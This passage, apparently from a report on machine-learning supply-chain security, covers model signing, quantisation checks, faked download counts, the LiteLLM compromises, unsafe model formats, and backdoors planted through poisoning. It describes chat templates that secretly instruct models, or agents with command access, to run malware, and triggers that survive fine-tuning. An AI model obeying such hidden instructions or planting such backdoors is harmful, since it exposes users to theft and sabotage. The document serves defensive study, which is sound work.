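The best-known proposal for signing shared models is *Position*, a paper by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that open models have the same supply chain risks as open software, and that attackers have already exploited some of them. An attacker can replace a model with malware, and a developer can train a model with a vulnerable version of a library, or on poisoned data or data they had no right to use. They propose that publishers sign models through Sigstore and also prove properties of the datasets they used.

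Signing deals with the first of these risks, replacement, if users know whose signature to expect. The part about datasets is more ambitious. If it worked, a publisher could show where the training data came from, and users could avoid a model whose data had a known problem, though they would still be exposed to poison that nobody had noticed.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's specification for signing models. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. But users still have to check the signatures by hand when they download a model, and the signatures don't protect users who skip this step.

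Publishers also tend to sign only part of a release. A model usually comes with settings and with templates, the text that the software wraps around the user's input. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that works through templates, and reports that publishers often sign the weights but leave out the templates because people expect to edit those. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would have stopped the attack.

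Very few models on Hugging Face had signatures when researchers last counted. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four sites that distribute shared resources, and their 2023 figures show how much each site's rules affect signing.

| Site | What it distributes | Position on signing | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java libraries | Compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
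| Docker Hub | Packaged programs | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python libraries | Played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

For Hugging Face, the percentages come from about 2.02 million changes to models during the year. About 1,240 of these changes were signed, and only 296 of the signatures were valid. If anything, the figure overstates how well the site's models are signed, because a signature there covers a single change and not the whole model, so one repository (the folder that holds a model and its history) can contain both signed and unsigned changes.

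The researchers couldn't find out why so many signatures were invalid because Hugging Face doesn't publish its contributors' public keys and declined to share them. Outsiders can see only whether the site marks each signature as valid. A user who wants signatures to protect against a compromised hub therefore has to trust that same hub to check them.

These counts are older than Meiklejohn and colleagues' proposal, and nobody seems to have published a newer one for the whole site. The share today is probably higher, because large companies have begun to sign, but it is unlikely to be high. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no sign that SolarWinds or other well-publicised attacks had led maintainers to sign more, but changes in a site's own policy did coincide with changes in signing. On the three sites where signing was voluntary, a package that already had one signature was about 40 times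 as likely as an average one to get another. They take this as evidence that starting is the hard part, although it may also be that a few maintainers care about signatures and many don't.

### The file that users actually run

A signature on a model's original weights also does not cover quantised copies, because quantising changes the file. Longpre and colleagues' download records show that the person who quantises a popular model is often not its maker.

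The quantiser can sign the new file, but as Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a dishonest quantiser could insert a backdoor before signing, and the signature would still be valid. To know that the copy is faithful, somebody has to quantise the original again in the same way and see whether they get the same file. Programmers already do this for ordinary software. After a decade of work, independent rebuilding now reproduces over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

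Liu and Tsai investigated whether the same check would work for quantised models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common file format for running models on ordinary computers. Two contained no model file. None of the other 198 had a complete record of what a stranger would need for the check: the original weights, the quantising program and its version, the calibration data that guided it, and how and where that program was built.

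The result of zero out of 198 is less serious than it sounds, partly because GGUF has no field for the build details, so no file could have passed on its own. The researchers also found no publisher who had put those details in the model's description. When they checked only whether the weights and calibration data were available, 148 repositories passed.

They then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could not recreate any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. The two missing details that mattered most were the exact recipe for how precisely to store each part of the model, and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Tiny rounding differences can make the quantising program choose another scale for a block of weights, which changes the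 file. With both details, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tried on one common type of processor and five on another.

So the main obstacle is missing records. One compiler setting, which isn't the default, gave the same output on every machine tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text. But the check has the same limit as Wheeler's. If the original weights contain a backdoor designed to survive quantising or to appear after it, an honest quantiser will reproduce it, and so will everyone who repeats the work.

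### What users check

Wenxin Jiang and colleagues at Purdue University and Loyola University Chicago carried out two early studies of how people choose and reuse models. The first, *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic et al., 2022), compared eight model hubs. Some accepted models only after staff review, and others published only their own staff's work. Hugging Face was the only one that let anybody upload a model without review, and with 60,904 models it was nearly 50 times as large as the next hub. Most of the models on the eight hubs had therefore passed no review.

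They also tested whether models performed as their makers claimed. Of 239 models for three tasks, 148 came with accuracy figures that the team could test, and many failed to reach them. Some were off by more than 5%, including models from large companies such as Facebook. Sloppy documentation is a more likely cause than sabotage, but users who are used to models falling short of their descriptions won't be suspicious when the cause is an attack.

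For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had published models on Hugging Face. The interviewees described a fairly careful process. They searched for models suited to their task, downloaded a few, fine-tuned and tested them, and compared the results. Eleven of the 12 had found missing or contradictory documentation, and nine complained that models didn't perform as advertised.

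These people mostly checked whether the model worked. Only three of the 12 mentioned security or privacy risks when discussing the difficulties of reuse. Otherwise they relied on reputation. Several preferred models from companies like Google and Meta on the grounds that "the datasets are carefully cleaned", which an outsider generally can't confirm. Almost all of the 12 paid attention to popularity, and one reason the study gives is the community's "trust in the model".

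Lohn's premise is therefore too simple. Users do check models, sometimes with considerable effort, but a competent attacker will have prepared for the check they make. The poisoned language model in Lohn's example would have passed every stage of the process the interviewees described.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common any habit is. The researchers recruited from the site's most prolific contributors, some of whom had published hundreds of models or more, and the average user probably checks less than they do. Not all of this reliance was trust, since three of the interviewees said they reused models because they didn't have the computing power to train their own.

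The same study measured how many publishers used the protections that Hugging Face offered. An organisation could receive a badge by proving that it controlled its web address, but only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had done so. Only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) contained signed changes. Users who wanted to check who was behind a model would usually have had nothing to check, so it would be unfair to blame them for carelessness, at least for the period before 2023.

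Later work has focused more on the models and the code that calls them than on what users think. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which studies how flagged models end up in other people's programs, reviews this research. In the studies it cites, developers often don't explicitly declare that their code depends on a model and track that dependence poorly, and the integrity of downloaded models is still an unsolved problem. Nothing in these studies suggests that users have become much more careful, though new interviews would be better evidence.

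Popularity still seems to attract users. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face, found that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those used for scientific papers, received 29 times as many downloads as those without. A DOI takes a publisher little effort to get and does not indicate whether a model is safe. It may make a model look more trustworthy, but well-known publishers may also be more likely to request one, and people may choose models that are already popular.

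### Faked popularity

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon afterwards a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face with a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's description. Its instructions were to download the repository and run a script that would set up the model. On Windows computers the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data.

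HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the repository as malicious on 7 May. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by then the repository had received over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it had also reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. Hugging Face has since disabled it.

HiddenLayer considered the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate. If so, they are a poor guide to how many people ran the script, and 244,000 should not be treated as a count of victims. They would still show that an attacker thought popularity worth faking and faked enough of it to top the list. The people Jiang and colleagues interviewed took popularity as a sign that others had found a model sound, but in this case it was probably the result of automated downloads.

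The simplest check, looking at the account name, would have exposed the fake, because the genuine model was in OpenAI's own account as openai/privacy-filter. A signature would have added little for anyone who overlooked the name, because the attacker could have validly signed the fake as Open-OSS. It would have protected only users who knew that the model should come from OpenAI and whose software rejected anything OpenAI hadn't signed. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, all from a different account, and several had the names of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen in their titles.

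## Malicious code in software tools and model files

The fake Privacy Filter installed ordinary Windows malware that did not depend on how models learn. Libraries are program code, and many model downloads contain code too, so attackers can often use the same methods against machine learning as against other software. In 2021, Lohn's evidence that attackers could corrupt libraries consisted of a flawed routine and some precedents from outside machine learning. In 2026, attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM, a library that lets programs send requests to language models from many companies.

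### Four routes into a library

| Route | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaw | The NumPy flaw reported in 2019 | A mistake that is already in the code |
| Malicious contributor | The new maintainer of event-stream | The confidence of whoever runs the project |
| Stolen publishing account | LiteLLM in March and October 2026 | A maintainer's password, key or token |
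| Impostor package | Open-OSS/privacy-filter | A name that users mistake for the real one |

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Attackers either imitate the name of a popular library or find another way to get people to install these packages. About 700 to 800 new projects appear on the site every day, which makes them hard to police, but a new package starts with no users. An attacker who steals the account of an established project can reach all of its users at once, and checking the name doesn't protect them because the malware is published under the project's real name.

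How a threat enters the software also affects whether users should update. Installing the newest version repairs an accidental flaw, but it can also install malware that an attacker released through a stolen account.

### The first attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM was a good target because developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week, and the programs that use it often hold passwords and keys for AI services. The attackers reached it through Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known security flaws.

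Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. Aqua thinks the attackers may have kept their access by using a credential that still worked to steal the new ones as they appeared. On 19 March the attackers put malicious code into Trivy.

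LiteLLM's build system automatically ran Trivy to check LiteLLM's code. According to the security company Forcepoint, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), the build system downloaded the corrupted version of Trivy, which searched the machine's memory and sent the attackers a token for publishing on PyPI. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the attack originated in Trivy.

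On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's usual release process, and they uploaded version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions contained malware that searched the user's computer for passwords, cloud credentials and keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. The malware was never in the source code on GitHub, so a developer who read the code there would not have found it.

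Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, reported the malware after it disrupted his computer. As with event-stream, somebody found the attack because the malicious code had a side effect that the attackers presumably didn't intend. Willison (2026) describes how McMahon then used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to inspect a fresh copy of the package in an isolated environment. Claude confirmed that the code was malicious and suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

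Accounts differ on how long users were exposed. LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026) repeat the figure on the company's behalf in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and that it blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, for a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes after rounding.

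PyPI's figure of two and a half hours is more credible than 40 minutes, partly because PyPI both received the upload and blocked it. It also fits the number of downloads better. Users downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 downloads a minute, well above the library's usual total of about 1,700. Over two and a half hours, it is about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual total. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations were set to fetch the latest version. The rest must have specified an older one, as LiteLLM's official Docker image did.

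The number of downloads doesn't show how many organisations lost data, since automated systems account for many of them. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive that the attackers had stolen. Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A single employee's password could put a company's domain in the archive, so the attackers may not have entered every company's systems. The archive is still much stronger evidence of harm than there was for event-stream, whose malware had one narrow target.

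Stolen credentials also let attackers corrupt more packages. If a developer who installs a corrupted package also maintains a different one, the malware may find a token for publishing it. The theft through Trivy also led to malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package, which stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. In May a separate campaign corrupted more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including mistralai, the library for using the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM wasn't affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the library.

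After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier releases on PyPI with the source code on GitHub, looked for known signs of the malware, and declared them all clean. This was a sound check for tampering, but eight of the 20 contained an accidental flaw that could let an outsider slip commands into LiteLLM's database. Dholakia and Jaffer say in *Security Update* that the flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and that the company learned of it through its programme of rewards for people who report flaws. Developers who stayed on one of those eight releases to avoid the malware were therefore still vulnerable.

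### The second attack

LiteLLM then made its release process much stricter. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the changes included signing its Docker images and allowing only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. The project also stopped using a long-lived PyPI token, the kind the attackers had stolen. Its own build system now published to PyPI with a new short-lived token for each release.

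*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the next attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system went into a public repository. The company's staff quickly removed the file and decided that the key needed replacing, but nobody replaced it.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter LiteLLM's internal system for running AI agents. The system held a GitHub token so that the agents could propose code changes. This token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The attacker also used it to steal two engineers' tokens, and could then propose a change under one name and approve it under another.

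The repository that controlled releases had stricter rules, and the attacker first tried and failed to get a change approved there. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn the rules off. After that, the release system took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. Publishing a release had also required the account tied to the office laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could publish bug fixes, and the attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove this rule too.

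Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Its malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated that users downloaded this version about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

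LiteLLM's own system had built and signed this version, so a signature check would have accepted it. The source code GitHub showed for the release was clean, as it had been in March. This is close to what Thompson described in 1984, except that the attacker corrupted the release system rather than the compiler.

The stricter process made the October attack harder, because the attacker had to get past several controls, whereas a single publishing token had been enough in March. But the organisation's owner could switch those controls off, and so could anyone with the owner's token.

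### Waiting before installing

PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing a new release, and the main installation tools can enforce this automatically. A three-day wait would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within three hours. It would not have helped with event-stream, whose malware went unnoticed for seven weeks. Waiting also relies on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, and if everyone waited three days, there would be fewer accidental discoveries like McMahon's.

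The wait also delays fixes for accidental flaws. PyPI therefore advises developers to exempt security fixes, and two popular updating tools do this by default. It also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every component, so an installation can't pick up new code unless the developer chooses to update. A lock file doesn't protect a developer who updates during the few hours when a malicious version is available.

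### AI systems that look for flaws

The October attacker got in through the forgotten key. When LiteLLM first reported the attack, it suspected a recently patched flaw, which was reasonable because outsiders had found several flaws in LiteLLM only weeks before.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to search LiteLLM's code for places where it runs user input as a program. One flaw they found let anyone start a session with a made-up token, and they confirmed that it worked on hundreds of internet-connected systems. Another let a logged-in user run any code with full control of the machine.

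An attacker could have carried out the same search, since LiteLLM's code is public. Both of the 2026 attacks relied on stolen credentials, so they are not evidence that attackers are doing this. Wiz's work shows that an AI system can help skilled researchers find serious flaws in a widely used library. It is a single case, and it does not show how often such searches succeed or how much time the AI system saved.

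It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Maintainers can search their code for flaws before they release it, which outsiders can't do. Once a release is public, though, an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to report it, wait for a fix and hope that users install it. Many users don't take precautions simpler than updating. Of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM systems that Wiz could reach over the internet, nearly one in ten either accepted the default master key or required no key.

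Better tools for finding flaws would do little to stop attacks made through stolen accounts, because the attacker adds the harmful code after the software has been searched for flaws. A model can help identify malware once somebody is suspicious, as Claude did for McMahon in March.

### A flaw peculiar to machine learning

An ordinary search for dangerous code could easily miss the flaw that let the picture of the Georgetown campus turn into a triceratops when it was shrunk. The shrinking routine did what its programmers intended, and the attack didn't run any code.

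Suppose the software has to shrink a photograph from 2,990 by 2,990 pixels to the 299 by 299 that the classifier requires. Each pixel in the small picture then stands for a block of 100 pixels in the large one. A thorough routine averages all 100, but a faster one may copy only one of them.

An attacker who knows which pixels the fast routine copies can change those and leave the rest alone. They make up 1% of the photograph, so a person still sees the campus, perhaps with some faint speckling. The small picture consists only of the changed pixels, so the classifier labels it a triceratops. Averaging defeats the attack because each changed pixel contributes only a hundredth of the result.

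In a photo album, the flaw would at worst produce a strange thumbnail, but in machine learning it is dangerous because a person may approve the full-size picture while the model acts on the shrunken one. The same trick could get past someone checking a training dataset at full size. Shared tools and models also make the attack easier, because an attacker who knows which public library and pretrained model a developer uses can work out both the shrinking method and the final size.

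### Why loading a model can run a program

Opening a model file can be unsafe in some formats, even though the weights are only numbers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that store a model as code from those that describe it as data.

Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores each object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Some objects can't be rebuilt without calling a function, so the format allows instructions that call functions. It doesn't limit these to harmless functions, so a malicious file can start a program on the user's computer and still produce a working model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, cite earlier research that found such files in circulation, some of which stole credentials or gave an outsider remote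 control of the machine.

PyTorch saves models with pickle, but it can load them in a restricted mode that accepts only weights and simple values. Hugging Face's safetensors format doesn't use pickle. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The file contains no instructions, so opening it can't run code unless the program that reads it has a flaw.

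Safetensors doesn't check whether the weights are safe to use, so a model stored in this format can still have a backdoor in its weights. The format also doesn't store the code that combines the weights into a working network. A library on the user's computer already contains that code for common designs, but the code for a new design may have to come from the same stranger who supplied the weights.

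Some formats try to store the whole model as data so that users don't need separate code. Digregorio and colleagues tested whether these formats were as safe as their makers suggested. They compared five machine-learning libraries, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, and five hubs, then examined the tools that advertised security and could save a complete model. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

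Some of these flaws were in Keras. Keras describes a model in JSON, a plain text format, but some models also include Python code written by their makers, which a setting called "safe mode" is supposed to block. The JSON text can't run by itself, but the library has to turn it into a working model. If the library doesn't properly limit which functions the text can name, whoever wrote the text can control what the computer does.

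Very few people had reported flaws in these tools before, and the six discoveries suggest that this was because hardly anyone had looked. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that words like "safe" in a setting's name or documentation made them more likely to trust it. Another tool, skops, lists any unfamiliar parts of a model for the user to approve before loading. This makes clearer what the tool can't decide, but it helps only users who can tell whether a part is dangerous.

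### Code that comes with the model

On Hugging Face, a repository can include Python files that tell the user's computer how to run a new kind of model. The site's library runs these files only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". Turning it on requires trust, because the files can then do anything the user's own programs can do. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models, came with code of this kind.

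Siddiq and colleagues measured how common this is on five hubs. They collected the file lists of every model repository and picked out those with a "custom code" label or with files that the loading software runs automatically. These repositories contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced which files call which others and kept the 67,009 that could run while a model loads. They then scanned these files for known weaknesses, using tools such as Bandit and Semgrep.

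| Hub | Model repositories | With custom code | Of these, flagged by Bandit | Of these, flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% |

The other two hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, had only 42 repositories between them, and all 42 used custom code.

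On Hugging Face, users are asked to run the maker's code in fewer than one repository in 50. These repositories may account for a larger share of downloads, since new designs from leading developers are both popular and likely to need custom code. Users created 4,898 such repositories in April 2025, up from a few dozen a month in late 2022.

The flagged shares are harder to interpret, partly because they depend heavily on the tool. Bandit flagged seven times as many repositories as Semgrep on OpenCSG but fewer than half as many on ModelScope. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were uses of "assert" statements, which are usually harmless. Semgrep's findings were more serious, and most involved code that loads pickle files unsafely. Both tools look for careless programming, so a flagged repository may be vulnerable without being malicious, and a competent attacker could write malicious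 code that neither tool flags.

Hugging Face already scans uploads for malware and dangerous pickle files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners of this kind on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads. This doesn't show that the code was safe, because the scanners mainly examine the model files, and the code is in separate files beside them. A user who sees that a model has passed a scan could easily assume that the scan also covered the code.

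Scanners have other limits. Many look for patterns from earlier attacks, so they can miss a new method or malware packed in an unusual way. They also can't determine a programmer's intent. A line that downloads a file from the internet looks much the same whether it fetches a dictionary or a password stealer. Even a correct result applies only to the version scanned.

### Instructions hidden in chat templates

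A chat template can also carry an attack. The template is a small script that marks which parts of a conversation came from the user and which from the model, and in the GGUF format it is stored inside the model file. Because the template can add text, whoever writes it can give the model instructions that the user never sees.

On 26 November 2026 a security project called malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for attacks of this kind. The project examined 572,184 templates and found five malicious models from two accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Users had downloaded these models 2,428 times by the next day.

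Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and together had 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models never reads. The template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied the command into Windows would start the hidden program. It stole passwords, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag either file. The program was compressed in one of the two files, which disguised the patterns that such tools search for.

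The three models from the other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that had permission to run commands. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script. The investigators couldn't recover everything the script would have installed.

Loading any of the five models was harmless in itself. The attack needed a person or an agent to run the command, so the number of victims is probably well below 2,428. Some users had downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November, while the templates were still harmless, so their copies contained the malware but nothing to start it.

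Neither attack relied on the weights, and malspark's tool can remove the malicious parts without changing the weights. Tests of how the weights behave would therefore not have detected either attack. A scan that reads templates and looks for attached programs would, however, miss a backdoor in the weights. It also can't assess custom Python code, or a script that the user runs separately, as in the fake Privacy Filter. Nor can it find models that their makers or Hugging Face have already removed, or templates that become malicious later. If malspark had scanned only templates, and a day earlier, it would have missed all the Mir2k models.

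Five is therefore a minimum count for one family of attacks on one day. It doesn't show that only one repository in 650,000 is malicious.

### Why rare attacks are hard to scan for

Because known attacks are so rare, even an accurate scanner would also raise mostly false alarms. If Hugging Face had a general scanner that caught all five of these models and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean ones, it would flag about 32,700 clean repositories, and only about one in 6,500 flagged repositories would be malicious. At ten minutes per alarm, one person working full time would need about three years to investigate them all.

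| Share of clean repositories wrongly flagged | Number wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged repository is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 32,700 | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | about 3,270 | 0.15% |
| 0.01% | about 330 | 1.5% |
| 0.001% | about 33 | 13% |
| 0.0001% | about 3 | 60% |

For most alarms to be real, the scanner would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 650,000 clean repositories. Even if malspark had missed some malicious repositories, and there were actually 500 that the scanner caught, over 98% of its alarms would be false if it wrongly flagged 1% of clean repositories.

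Searching for something very specific, as malspark did, can reduce false alarms. Few legitimate models have a Windows program attached to their weights, so a rule that looks for one should rarely flag a safe model. But each such rule detects only one method of attack, and an attacker can switch to another.

A hub could also spread the work by scanning repositories as they arrive. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a thousand new models would produce about ten false alarms, which a small team could investigate the same day. But the Mir2k models' templates were clean when they arrived, and the account replaced them four days after creating its repositories. The hub would have to scan every later change too, and users who had downloaded a model before a change would need to know which version they had.

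## Hidden behaviour in pretrained models

A backdoor in a model's weights is learned behaviour, so scans for malicious code can't find it. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights directly.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines a backdoored model in a way that researchers still use. The model is about as accurate as an honestly trained one on ordinary inputs, so a user who tests it will accept it, but its output differs from the honest model's on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that output in advance, while an untargeted attack only requires the output to be wrong.

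### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker chose. Both are hard to interpret without the same measurements for a clean model.

Suppose the kitchen firm's 300 test messages include 100 complaints, and an attacker wants the classifier to label any complaint containing "cf" as "other", so that nobody answers it. The table uses invented numbers to compare a classifier built on a clean language model with one built on a backdoored model.

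| | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints labelled correctly | 88 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Other messages labelled correctly | 182 of 200 | 182 of 200 |
| Clean accuracy | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Complaints labelled "other" after adding "cf" | 12 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

The two classifiers' scores on the firm's test differ by one message, and the firm would see only one of those scores. The attack success rate is 97%, but the clean classifier, which has no backdoor triggered by "cf", also mislabels 12% of the same complaints. The backdoor therefore adds 85 percentage points.

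Researchers also report a false triggering rate, which is how often the model gives the attacker's output when the trigger is absent. In the example it is 13%, hardly more than the clean classifier's 12%. A classifier that labelled every message "other" would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its false triggering rate would also be 100%.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, show why it matters to compare poisoned models with models trained on clean data. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. The poisoned training data included malicious alerts from a user called Alice, labelled benign. Both poisoned models then classified all of Alice's malicious alerts as benign. But with clean training data, Llama still misclassified 20% of those alerts and Qwen 71%,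 so the poisoning added 80 percentage points for Llama and only 29 for Qwen.

Even those gains may not show a backdoor, because the poisoned models may have called every alert benign. Both scored 82.7% on the general test, and a model that called everything benign would score about the same, since 850 of the 1,000 alerts in the original dataset were benign. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen had scored 17.3%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the original model called every alert malicious and the poisoned one called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models missed, which would show whether they called everything benign.

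### Bias, error and crafted inputs

Any classifier makes ordinary errors, which no secret signal controls. Bias is more systematic. The kitchen firm's classifier might often miss complaints written in imperfect English because its training reviews included few of them. But the firm could discover this by testing enough messages of that kind, without having to guess a signal that somebody had chosen to be hard to guess.

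An attacker can also study a model that no one has tampered with after it is trained and craft an input that produces a wrong output. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as exploiting bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker who plants a backdoor acts before the user gets the model and can choose almost any trigger, including one that looks innocent.

Some models that nobody has tampered with respond to a particular pattern much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) calls this a natural backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies these in 40 image models and 14 language models. Finding a pattern that reliably fools a downloaded model therefore does not prove that anyone attacked it.

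### BadNets and the supply chain

Gu and colleagues began with a program that reads handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. For each of the 90 ways of swapping one digit for another, they trained a model to make that swap when the pixel was present. The models' error rates on ordinary digits were at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean model's, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger.

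They then used 8,612 images of American traffic signs to train a model that recognises stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. All three versions of the model misread more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1 to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the trigger. The researchers also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

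In the experiment closest to how people use shared models, an unsuspecting user downloads the American model and retrains it on clean images of Swedish signs.

| Accuracy on Swedish signs | Without the sticker | With the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on a backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Built on a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

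The user had no reason to suspect the backdoored model, which was slightly more accurate on clean signs than the model without a backdoor. But the sticker had much less effect than before retraining. Gu and colleagues could strengthen the effect by amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker, though the model then lost some accuracy on clean signs. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the user retrained only the last layers of the network and left the earlier ones unchanged.

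*BadNets* framed this as a supply chain problem. The most popular source of pretrained models at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki that listed 39 of them. An attacker could have edited the wiki to add a model or redirect the link to an existing one. *BadNets* reported that 22 entries had no hash. One well-known model had a hash that didn't match its file, probably because its maker had forgotten to update the hash, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

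### Triggers that survive fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) describe the review classifier with the triggers "cf" and "bb" in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They planted backdoors in BERT, then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews as an ordinary user would. The attacker could not control the fine-tuning. In the harder version, the attacker had also never seen the user's data and had to prepare the attack with other reviews.

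When Kurita and colleagues prepared the attack with Amazon reviews, the finished classifier labelled 100% of negative film reviews as positive once they inserted a trigger, compared with 4.2% for a clean classifier. The compromised classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.4%, compared with 92.9% for the clean one. The attack also succeeded every time when the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, instead of odd letter combinations. A company could therefore in principle make classifiers favour reviews that mention it.

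When the user trained with larger adjustments to the weights and fewer reviews per round, the success rate of the strongest attack method fell to between 50 and 63%. These settings also lowered the clean classifier's accuracy by two points, so a user would have had little reason to choose them. The attack was also less effective against spam filters. It got at most about 58% of spam past a filter that still worked normally, perhaps because spam contains many other signs of being spam.

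### Why clean data doesn't remove a backdoor

If none of the user's fine-tuning examples contains the trigger, the backdoor never causes an error for training to correct. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor, but only as a side effect of other changes to the model.

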